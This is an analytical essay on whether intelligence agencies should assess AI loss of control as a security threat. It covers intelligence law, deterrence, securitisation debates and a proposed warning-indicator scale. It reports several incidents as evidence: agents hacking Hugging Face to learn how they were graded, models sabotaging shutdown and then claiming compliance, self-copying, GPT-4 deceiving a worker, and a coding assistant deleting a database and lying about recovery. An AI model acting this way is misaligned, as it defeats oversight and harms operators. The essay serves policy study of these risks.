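DHS defines intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective". Whether a machine can meet that definition depends on one's view of machine minds. The department also defines adversary intent more narrowly, as the desire or design to carry out a type of attack or to attack a type of target. The agent in the example has no such design, and harms the hospitals as a side effect of staying in operation.

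AI researchers explain how this could happen through convergent instrumental goals, intermediate aims that help with almost any final goal. An agent running a cloud service and an agent searching for new drugs would both do better if they had more computing power and nobody could switch them off. The Federation of American Scientists describes controlled tests in which models with broad goals tampered with the conditions of their evaluation or resisted shutdown. It also reports critics' objections that many of the tests used artificial settings or prompts that may have encouraged the behaviour, and that a model that can act this way under special conditions may not be likely to do so in ordinary use.

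The break-in at Hugging Face a few months after that report weakened the critics' case because it affected a real company's systems, although OpenAI was evaluating the agents at the time. But the criticism is about how often such behaviour will occur. It doesn't make the test suit AI any better, because an agent that misbehaves without prompting may still not be hostile.

Governments already assess accidents and epidemics, which involve no hostile intent, and some definitions of insider risk don't require intent either. Unlike a chemical leak, however, a misaligned AI agent might look for ways around the measures meant to stop it. It may do so without ill will towards the people it harms, or any awareness that it is doing wrong. Of the ways AI fits the usual definition of a threat poorly, this combination of purposeful, adaptive behaviour and no ill will is the closest to being unique to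 AI.

Defenders of the capability and intent test can answer that analysts never observe intent directly, even in people. *From the Mind to the Feet*, a collection of twelve essays for American defence and intelligence officials, treats intent as an elusive concept and examines its indicators and its relation to behaviour. Analysts could study an AI system similarly, by recording what it tends to do when it has the opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report* calls such a tendency a "propensity", and analysts could substitute it for intent in Singer's formula. But propensity would be less useful for predicting targets. Knowing that a terrorist group hates a particular government helps analysts guess whom it will attack, whereas an AI system with a propensity to acquire money and computing power could use them for almost anything.

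### Watching an American company

The example begins inside an American company, where American intelligence agencies have the least freedom to investigate. Their main rules are in *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended. Under the order, a corporation is a "United States person" if it is incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may collect information about such a company only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved, and only if the information is of a permitted type, such as public information, information the company agrees to provide, or foreign intelligence.

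Foreign intelligence must concern foreign governments, organisations or people, or international terrorists. Counterintelligence concerns spying, sabotage and assassination on behalf of foreign interests or terrorists. A fault in an American company's software fits neither definition. If CIA officers suspected before the escape that the company was losing control of its agents, they could read its publications and accept whatever it offered, but they could not tap its internal messages, because the order bars the CIA from electronic surveillance inside the country except for training, testing and countermeasures.

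The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has more freedom to act at home, but the order still restricts it. Before the FBI can use an intelligence technique that would require a warrant in a criminal case, the Attorney General must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The FBI could open an ordinary criminal investigation once the AI agent began stealing, and agencies would have more freedom once the copies reached a foreign hosting company. By either point, the original company would already have lost control of the AI agent.

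Lone attackers raise a similar problem. The U.S. Intelligence Community judges that a terrorist attack in the United States would most likely come from lone offenders based there. It includes them in its assessment partly because they take inspiration from foreign ideologies and propaganda, whereas a runaway AI agent may have no foreign connection. Domestic chemical accidents and disease outbreaks cause less legal difficulty because looking for them is the job of inspectors and health officials, not the CIA.

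The rules hinder collection more than analysis. The executive order's definition of national intelligence covers information from inside or outside the country about threats to its people, property or interests, and about any other matter bearing on national or homeland security. The intelligence offices of the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy may also collect information openly to support their departments' work. Analysts could therefore write an assessment of loss of control using public reports and information that developers volunteer.

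Some internal rules are also broader than the order suggests. The Intercept (2014) reported on documents showing that the Defense Intelligence Agency allowed collection on American companies if the information fell into one of 16 categories. One category covered commercial organisations believed to have some relationship with foreign organisations or people, which might describe most large AI developers. But using this category to look for software faults would stretch a rule meant for foreign connections, and an agreement with the company would be easier to defend.

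### Deterring something with no leadership

Deterrence depends on an opponent who can notice a threat, weigh the costs and change course. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, argue that an uncontrolled AI system is unlikely to behave this way. In their view, defence planners prepare for human opponents, state or non-state, and a powerful rogue AI would be a new class of threat actor. If it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, then sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect.

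AI could weaken deterrence between human adversaries. A rival might find a way to prevent the United States from responding to an attack, a victim might be unable to tell who was responsible, or a crisis might escalate too quickly. In each case, there is still a government or group that could in principle fear retaliation. A rogue AI, by contrast, has no leaders to contact and no territory to threaten, and destroying one copy may do little to deter the others.

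The argument is strongest on these practical obstacles and weaker in its claim that such a system could not be coerced. Generous and colleagues describe the system as self-preserving, which implies that it has something to lose. A system that plans ahead may also take obstacles into account. DHS distinguishes deterrence by punishment from measures that reduce an adversary's confidence of success, such as fences and checkpoints. Measures of that kind might work on an AI agent. If every cloud company checked its customers' identities, for instance, an agent might calculate that copying itself was not worth trying. Threatening to shut the agent down could have the opposite effect, judging by the tests in which models resisted shutdown.

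Misaligned AI shares its lack of a leadership that could be deterred with other threats. Floods and viruses cannot be deterred at all, and the threat of prison means little to a suicide bomber. This lack matters more for defence ministries than for health departments because defence relies more on the fear of retaliation.

One reply is to direct deterrence at the people who build AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a name that echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which states restrain one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Such threats might discourage a government from running a reckless project, but they would not stop copies of an AI that had already escaped, and they work only if states can find each other's projects.

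Generous and colleagues suggest remedies for rogue AI that rely very little on threats. They want disciplined monitoring, including a computer isolated from outside networks where researchers could study rogue AI in realistic conditions. They also want better secrecy, because developers train AI on published accounts of how to detect malicious behaviour. Generous and colleagues compare this to giving an adversary the country's war plans. They call for dedicated teams and resources to be ready before an emergency, though they accept that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term. The paper also argues for a large new computing facility at the national laboratories, so its authors' institution would benefit if the government accepted their account of the danger.

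### Evidence, speed and precedent

AI companies hold much of the best evidence about loss of control, including test results, records of what agents have done, and unreleased models. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants agencies to have trusted channels to developers and enough expertise to judge claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies' assurances.

Hostile states hide their weapons programmes too, and the operators of nuclear plants know more about their reactors than the public does. Governments can at least require a company to report, which they cannot do with a foreign weapons laboratory. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice already include obligations for developers to assess and reduce loss-of-control dangers. Two US senators have also proposed a federal bill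 on the subject.

Reporting rules help only if companies know the information they are required to report. The federation notes that developers have difficulty interpreting advanced systems, and that some models recognise when they are being tested. A company could honestly report a good result that is weak evidence of how its model will behave in use. A nuclear plant's owner may also misread a gauge, but the reactor does not behave differently because an inspector is present. The risk of misleading results is a reason for governments to run their own tests, as Generous and colleagues propose, although government testers would face the same difficulty.

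Another problem is that the public threat assessment comes out once a year, and a developer can release a much more capable model between editions. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model can run it on existing computers. Missiles, by contrast, need factories, test sites and years of work, which is partly why analysts can attempt to forecast their numbers years ahead. The U.S. Intelligence Community projects that the number of missiles threatening the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

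Generous and colleagues describe the difficulty as a mismatch between the pace of defence programmes and the pace of science. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, they calculate, the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold soon achieved would not have arrived until the 2070s. Meanwhile, the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, was not due to be finished until 2031. The protein example shows how badly a straight-line forecast can fail, though it concerns scientific progress in general rather than an AI system's ability to escape control.

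Epidemics also develop faster than annual reports can track, and the 2026 threat assessment notes that both sides in Ukraine have devised new measures and countermeasures within weeks. Agencies can brief officials whenever they need to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* recommends tracking a small set of indicators between reports and tying them to decisions, such as how well AI systems work alone on longer tasks and how much they contribute to research and development. An annual assessment can still record the general judgment, as long as readers don't conclude that a new model is safe because the assessment doesn't mention it.

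The last difficulty is that no AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, so analysts have no base rate, or record of how often such events occur. Other extreme risks share this problem. DHS acknowledges that past frequencies generally cannot give a precise estimate for new or rare events, such as a catastrophic terrorist attack. AI systems also keep changing, so ten years without a catastrophe from one generation of models would be weaker evidence about the next generation than ten years without a flood would be about a river.

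Analysts can express a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives, although it is disputed whether such estimates deserve much trust. They can also use break-even analysis, which the DHS glossary describes as a way to find the minimum probability at which a security measure is worth its cost. Suppose a monitoring programme costs $50 million a year and would halve the losses from a $100 billion incident. The programme pays for itself if the yearly chance of the incident is above 0.1 per cent. Officials still have to judge whether the chance is above that threshold, but this is easier than estimating it exactly.

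### Threats without enemies

Security scholars were debating dangers with no enemy behind them long before AI entered the discussion. In 1983 the American political scientist Richard Ullman proposed a definition of a national security threat that required no hostile actor. A threat could be a series of events that drastically reduced a population's quality of life within a short time, or one that significantly narrowed the choices open to its government or to private groups. He had in mind natural disasters and shortages as well as war. A 1993 book on the environment, edited by Gwyn Prins, was titled *Threats Without Enemies*.

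Ullman's definition covers loss of control fairly well. The runaway agent could qualify by suddenly harming the public. The case of the electricity operator that can no longer run its grid by hand would qualify because the operator has lost choices, even if it lost them slowly.

Other scholars thought such definitions too broad. Daniel Deudney argued in 1990 that environmental damage has little in common with war, because people plan wars but mostly damage the environment as a side effect of other activities. He also argued that armies and secret services are poorly suited to cleaning up pollution. Stephen Walt warned a year later that security studies would lose its coherence if it took in every serious problem. In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea of securitisation, in which leaders present an issue as a security threat to make exceptional measures acceptable.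 They pointed out drawbacks of the label, such as secrecy and less public debate.

Deudney's distinction only partly excludes AI. Misalignment is usually an unintended result of commercial work, much like pollution, and engineers are better placed than soldiers to prevent it. An AI that escaped, however, might hide, adapt and break into networks, and responders would then need some of the skills that security agencies use against people. The concern about securitisation applies more directly. Officials who are used to looking for enemies may treat a shared technical problem as a question about a rival's intentions. The American threat assessment largely does this when it discusses AI as a contest with China.

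American homeland security officials never fully settled whether a threat, by definition, requires intent and capability. The definition that FEMA, the federal emergency agency, reproduces from the 2010 glossary covers any natural or human-made occurrence that could cause harm, including a hurricane. Elsewhere in the same glossary, a threat has both intent and capability, and a hazard differs from a threat because it "is not directed". The IADC Lexicon, which reprints the entry for "threat", includes a note that partly reconciles the two definitions. According to the note, analysts estimate how likely an adversary is to attempt an attack by considering intent and capability, and they estimate other hazards differently. A misaligned agent could count as a threat under the broad definition, but an analyst would still have to choose which method to use.

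Treating misaligned AI as an accident would avoid the question of intent. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which the Federation of American Scientists applies to AI, holds that some failures should be expected in complex systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for operators to respond. Research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, is more hopeful. It attributes their safety to careful training, constant monitoring and a willingness to stop work when something looks wrong. But the federation points out that both approaches assume people keep final authority over the system, and this assumption fails in a loss of control.

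## The view that AI only magnifies existing threats

Some critics accept that AI is dangerous but oppose a separate entry for loss of control. They argue that AI makes cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons programmes faster and cheaper, so analysts should cover it under those headings and leave out speculation about machines escaping control. Other critics think loss of control is possible but fear how security agencies would handle the subject if they took charge of it.

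### Old dangers made faster and cheaper

The journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026) made the first argument in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* in September 2026, when the news was full of warnings of human extinction. He advised readers to listen instead to the spy agencies, which, according to him, believe that AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there". He quoted the two sentences about human control from the 2026 threat assessment and a third about the significant impact that AI and quantum computing are expected to have on national security. He wrote that the eighteen agencies had nothing else to say about the dangers of AI.

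Klippenstein's evidence that AI magnifies existing threats comes mostly from the Department of Homeland Security's October 2024 assessment, which lists five problems. He finds something old in nearly all of them. He sees AI disinformation as the usual propaganda, produced faster and in greater quantity, and thinks much the same of hacking and financial crime. Extremists were radicalising people on social media long before chatbots. Officials have worried about the spread of chemical and biological knowledge since at least the Clinton administration. The fifth problem concerns people who break an AI system's safety controls or poison its training data, so a human is still to blame. He also cites RAND's study of catastrophic risks, which describes AI as adding chaos to problems that people already face.

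The argument has practical appeal. An analyst who has followed ransomware gangs for ten years can probably judge what AI does for them better than a new AI desk could, and a hospital must fix the same network weakness whether a person or a program finds it. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) praise the agencies for treating AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers for adversary operations". Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) likewise describes AI's role in the assessment as shaping the threats from hostile states and terrorists.

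This view assumes an existing threat for AI to magnify, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not working for a hostile state or a gang. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Some other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

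The cyber heading covers the damage from such incidents well enough, but it is less useful for warning. Analysts of cyber threats mostly watch foreign agencies and criminals, and the early signs here were inside an American company's test programme. Klippenstein's argument therefore works for misuse, the main subject of the Homeland Security list, but not for loss of control, which a separate entry would cover.

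### The sceptical researchers

Several prominent AI researchers blame these incidents on careless engineering. One is Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and the founder of AMI Labs, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He called the incidents totally preventable and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

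In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun went further and said that AI taking over the world was science fiction. According to the Korean-language report by Park (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces existing human knowledge. He also said that AI improves gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take charge. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI would be safer than building a jet.

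In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at a French research institute, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. But when Cerf asked whether the Hugging Face break-in was only "fear marketing" or also reflected something new in the models, Jordan said it was both.

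Preventability is a weak reason to leave a danger off a list of threats. Governments plan for many preventable industrial accidents, and chemical plants and jets are as safe as they are partly because regulators require it. LeCun's claim that the agents did what people asked is also disputable, because the UN panel thought a misaligned goal had contributed to the break-in.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a more careful version of the sceptical case. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet rather than treating it as a separate species. They still regard the 2026 incidents as primarily a security matter. In their view, people who treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself assume that it brings an endless list of risks. They would rather identify particular risks, such as cyberattacks,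 biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. That is probably the best argument for using the existing headings.

However, Kapoor and Narayanan say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, even though known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity. This weakens LeCun's argument from gradual progress, because an agent that excels at hacking may not need to excel at anything else to escape. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort that the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and bad at hiding their tracks, when the public learned of them. How reassuring this is depends on the pace of progress. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November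 that some experts expect superintelligent AI as soon as 2027.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) objects to the word "rogue" on philosophical grounds. Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra argue that a truly general intelligence would question an instruction once events showed it to be absurd, and that a model that carries on regardless has reached the limits of its generality. They may be right, but this makes little difference to an emergency planner, because an agent that cannot recognize that its plan has become absurd can still bring down a hospital's network.

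### What the agencies' silence shows

Klippenstein reasons that the agencies considered AI and mentioned no uprising, so they presumably do not expect one. That follows only if they would probably have included an entry had they taken the danger seriously. They might not have, because the assessment focuses on roughly the coming year, is organised around adversaries, and closed in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face break-in.

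As a hypothetical example, suppose the agencies would leave out loss of control nine times in ten if they thought it fanciful, and seven times in ten if they took it seriously but expected it later than next year. A reader who initially thought these two explanations equally likely should, after seeing the omission, raise the probability of the first from 50 to about 56 per cent.

An omission from a threat assessment can reflect what the government of the day wants to hear about. Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI's role in disinformation or election interference in the 2026 report or at the hearing, although officials had discussed both at length in 2024. Klippenstein's reasoning would imply that the agencies had stopped believing in AI disinformation, even though it is on the Homeland Security list he relies on. A likelier explanation, which Defense One points to, is that the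 Trump administration and its party had spent two years dismantling efforts to counter misinformation.

Klippenstein's "sum total" also leaves out Gabbard's stronger warning to the Senate. And governments study dangers that their public threat reports omit. Britain's science department includes loss-of-control scenarios in its own register. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day AI scenario exercise with the think tank CIGI in spring 2025. CIGI's preliminary report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to begin assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

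Still, the limits of the American document don't fully explain why it has no entry on loss of control. Its drafters looked well beyond a year when they wrote about quantum computers and missiles, capabilities that a rival state might have. The omission is fair evidence that they did not see loss of control as a subject for this report, but readers can infer little from it about how likely the drafters think loss of control is.

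### Crowded lists and interested parties

A threat assessment is useful because it is selective. Its entries compete for analysts, secret collection and the attention of senators who may read only a few pages. Montgomery and Yang already complain that the 2026 edition "hedges on the most pressing threats", by which they mean current cyber operations, the most likely form of a Taiwan crisis and the situation in Europe. A critic with their priorities could fairly ask why the agencies should devote a page to AI loss of control, which has never happened.

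Speculative dangers are also hard to rank. If analysts multiply likelihood by harm, a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80,000 expected deaths a year, which ranks it above many threats with a long record of victims. If the true chance is a thousand times smaller, the figure is 80. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on a guess that nobody can check, and an advocate can raise it by guessing higher.

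Experts have misled governments about threats before. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, recalls that the physicist Edward Teller helped get false claims about Soviet capabilities accepted in Washington during the debates over the "Star Wars" missile defence plan.

These are good reasons to keep an entry on loss of control short, and not to rank it higher just because multiplying its likelihood by its severity gives a large number. They are weaker reasons to omit it, because leaving a danger out is different from ranking it low. A short paragraph could call loss of control unlikely in the coming year and name the developments that would change that judgment, which would give readers something to check later. The Federation of American Scientists adds that waiting for definitive evidence may carry its own risks when AI is changing quickly.

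Critics also argue that the alarm benefits AI companies and their executives. Klippenstein argues that it gives the executives publicity and makes AI a national security issue, on a par with nuclear weapons and too important for a "meddlesome public" to interfere with. He recalls that in October 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of fearmongering to obtain rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Jordan told Cerf that companies preparing to go public wanted "a ready-made excuse" for missing their targets, namely that they were busy saving humanity. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) objects that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while the executives grow rich.

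It is unclear whether AI companies benefit from raising alarm. LeCun now calls it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", according to Forlini. Both of his complaints could be true, since a warning might frighten customers and still lead to licensing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The sceptics have interests too. Klippenstein points out that LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known critic of extinction warnings, promote open-weight AI, which anyone can download and strict licensing would hurt.

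Some of the people giving warnings have no such product to sell. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) covers one of them. Even Jordan, who dismisses Hinton's argument for superintelligence as science fiction, calls Bengio "a little different" because Bengio does practical work on safety. Jordan is harsher about young researchers who resign in protest, saying they claim to give up money but already have their stock options.

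Doubts about AI companies' motives are a reason to distrust their statements, whether they play the risk up or down. These doubts make an independent government assessment more useful, provided the government can get evidence beyond the companies' announcements.

### What a security label does

The second objection would hold even if loss of control were likely. It draws on securitisation theory, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The theory keeps the traditional idea that security is about survival but shifts attention to how people come to see an issue as a matter of life and death, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains. This can happen in military, environmental, economic, social or political affairs.

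The process starts with a speech act, a statement that performs an action as well as describing something. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the book's comparisons to placing a bet, making a promise and naming a ship. A person with authority, the securitising actor, declares that something threatens the survival of a valued object, such as the nation, and that only extraordinary measures can save it. An audience then has to accept the claim. If it does, leaders can do things that ordinary politics would not allow, such as acting in secret or bypassing usual procedures.

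Deogin illustrates the point with two countries. Pollution from a power station near the border kills ten of the neighbouring country's citizens a year, and nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the station. If the first country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a real possibility. The number of deaths doesn't explain the difference. The theory also doesn't imply that securitised dangers are imaginary, since it describes how a claim gains acceptance, whether or not the claim is true.

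Applied to AI, the theory predicts three kinds of harm. The first is secrecy. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people who work with a technology can compare alarming claims about it with their own experience. If governments move advanced AI into classified programmes, few people can make that comparison, so the claims go largely unchallenged.

The second is a change of ownership, in which decisions about AI pass from civilian and commercial hands to national security officials. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, describes a spectrum that runs from the internet, which is mostly civilian, through energy production to the Manhattan Project. Each transfer of decisions to security officials moves AI towards the Manhattan Project end. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial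 general intelligence.

The third is racing. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied how states responded to possible threats to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone hole. By Deogin's account, great powers failed to act together when each saw the issue as a matter of national survival, and cooperated more successfully when they agreed that all humanity was in danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds a similar effect in American AI policy, where equating AI leadership with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". AI companies adopted that language in their submissions to the government, so they may have more to gain from alarm about China than from alarm about their own products.

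### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press for *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, the most detailed study of this language. They distinguish a logic of threat, in which speakers name an enemy and call for urgent, exceptional measures, from a logic of risk, in which speakers look for conditions that could lead to harm and call for precautions. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI mentioned China 696 times, and about 11 per cent of its coded passages concerned militarisation and 3 per cent regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 2 per cent concerned militarisation and 20 per cent regulation.

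These figures measure the vocabulary of two documents written for different purposes. They show that a security commission used the language of threats, but not that this language changed what the government did. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, argues that securitisation theory can explain how AI got onto the security agenda but does little to explain why governments with similar rhetoric then adopt different policies.

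Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk because it leaves more room for ordinary regulation and for cooperation between states. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are less sure that it is safer. A threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk can be distant and uncertain, so a government that uses security powers against risks may never run out of things to guard against. They also object to securing humanity as a whole, because somebody has to decide what humanity needs. They warn that in practice this could mean rule by "a global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy.

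The best reply to the second objection is that, even if the theory is right, the label's effect depends on what it is applied to. Deogin criticizes *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times, and treats China as the main danger. Deogin expects such language to speed up AI development, but makes an exception for cases where people see the AI itself as the threat, because that tends to put all of humanity on the same side. An entry on loss of control would present the AI itself as the threat.

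Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also think that calling a threat a national security issue can sometimes help everyone. States gave up their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated a treaty. An American rule requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft would also make it harder for terrorists to obtain them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells include loss of control among the dangers that affect each state as well as the whole world, so governments could cooperate on it out of self-interest. *Superintelligence Strategy* goes further and calls national security the most effective framework for dealing with AI, citing earlier work on dangerous technologies with both civilian and military uses.

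The entry's placement would affect which of these outcomes is more likely. In the technology chapter of the American assessment, a paragraph on loss of control could easily become another argument for reaching advanced AI before China does.

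## The view that intelligence agencies should watch for it as a threat in its own right

Some security researchers want governments to watch continuously for loss of control, instead of only covering it in a yearly assessment. They propose using a method that American agencies developed to detect when an enemy is preparing to attack. Others describe an escaped AI system as a new kind of actor, which agencies would have to track much as they track a terrorist group.

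### A method from the Cold War

Indications and warning is a method of watching for a threat that analysts can describe in advance but whose timing they cannot predict. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) traces the American version to the years after the Second World War, when officials wanted early notice of missile launches, troop deployments and build-ups of equipment. Analysts work out what an enemy would have to do before attacking, such as cancelling leave or moving ammunition to the border, and tell collectors to look for it. They also need to know how often each sign appears in an ordinary month, because military exercises can produce the same signs. When several signs appear together, officials raise the alert level and take the steps agreed for that level.

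The method has produced both false alarms and missed attacks. In the autumn of 1973, Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing, but its analysts took the Egyptian movements for an exercise. They were convinced that Egypt would not go to war until it had the weapons to strike deep inside Israel. Israel had also gone on alert that spring and no attack had come, which made the signs easier to discount in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked.

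A list of signs can also create false alarms. In 1981 the KGB ordered its officers in Western capitals to look for signs that a nuclear strike was being prepared, such as lights on late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that colleagues who did not believe in the danger still reported such signs because Moscow had asked for them. Their superiors then treated the reports as evidence of the danger.

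### Seven indicators

Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors wrote their proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They drew on four closed meetings in 2025 with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts, and on two crisis exercises. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority.

The American military defines an indicator as information about "the intention or capability of an adversary". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave out the adversary and define an indicator as a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control. They define an indication as a documented case of that behaviour, in a laboratory or in real use. For example, the possibility that a model will resist shutdown is an indicator, and a record of a model doing so is an indication. This partly avoids the problem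 of intent, because analysts can start from what a system does.

They propose seven indicators:

- Scheming is the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by a system that appears to comply.
- Manipulation is finding and exploiting people who are easy to influence, or working with other AI systems to get around human control. In one study, models learned to single out susceptible users even when these were only 2 per cent of the total, and behaved properly with everyone else.
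- Deception is the systematic creation of false beliefs in people. Before the release of GPT-4, testers asked it to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. It hired a human worker and claimed to have a vision impairment.
- Self-preservation is avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement. In experiments, several models that expected their developers to replace them occasionally copied themselves to other servers or deleted their successors.
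- Unauthorised resource acquisition is obtaining computing tools, permissions, data or human help beyond what the operators allow.
- Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, as when the video-game agent ignored the coin that researchers had moved.
- Model and behaviour drift is the gradual weakening of a system's safety training after release. The category also includes a future danger, recursive self-improvement.

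Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have already appeared, and describe eleven cases. They classify none of these as unauthorised resource acquisition, although the worker GPT-4 hired and the models that copied themselves come close. The gap matters because this indicator is among the easiest to observe. An operator can log unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permission without interpreting a model's reasoning.

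Some of the other cases are weak evidence. The case for drift cites a study of ChatGPT by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models, so it could not show that use had worn down the safety training of a single model. GPT-4 had become less willing to answer sensitive questions. Another case concerns AI-written software, in which researchers found security flaws in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 files. Such flaws can do a lot of damage, but human programmers introduce them too, and they are weak evidence that people are losing control of the system that wrote the code.

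### From level 0 to level 5

The warning scale is based first on where the behaviour occurs, then on how often it occurs, how many indicators appear together and how much harm results.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
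| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; or once-rare behaviour that becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls and corrective measures fail, with harm on a large scale; or a system pursues misaligned goals by itself, with effects that spread across critical infrastructure or other connected systems |

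One of the eleven cases shows how an analyst might use the scale. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had models work in a closed environment and arranged for it to shut down before they finished. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Sabotage became less common when the researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority, but some models persisted. Some also claimed afterwards that they had complied.

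The analyst would match the sabotage to the self-preservation indicator and record an indication. Because the sabotage happened in a controlled test, the level would be 1. But other experiments have found self-preservation too, and several research findings on the same indicator are enough for level 2. If the model then gave a false account of what happened, the analyst could add deception, and two indicators in the same system meet one of the criteria for level 3. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link many of their criteria with "and/or", so a single laboratory result could justify any of three levels.

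The same problem affects level 4. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that the operators could not restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues identify deception, self-preservation and scheming in the incident. It also involved concealment and measurable harm, so it meets three of the criteria for "severe", yet they describe it as "isolated and quickly contained".

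In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma suggested a simpler test, which separates level 3 from level 4 by whether people can, in theory, still reverse what is happening. By that test, the database incident belongs below level 4 because the operators could restore the data after all. Reversibility is a better dividing line than a count of indicators because it is close to what loss of control means.

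The scale also mixes two kinds of measurement. Its designers cite Britain's terrorism threat levels and DEFCON, the American scale of military readiness, as models. A British terrorism level is a judgment of how likely an attack is, but the AI levels mostly record what has already happened, which makes them closer to a scale for grading accidents. They also lack the agreed responses that make a military alert useful. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues promise advice on reducing the risk in later publications, but for now an official who learned that the level had risen from 2 to 3 would not know what to do differently.

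### An escaped system as a new actor

Kelly, a retired FBI agent who also served on the National Security Council staff, argues that loss of control is a national security matter because AI could undermine people's ability to govern themselves, whichever country develops it. Kelly's concern is the technology, and the argument does not depend on treating an AI system as an opponent. Other researchers come closer to treating AI that way.

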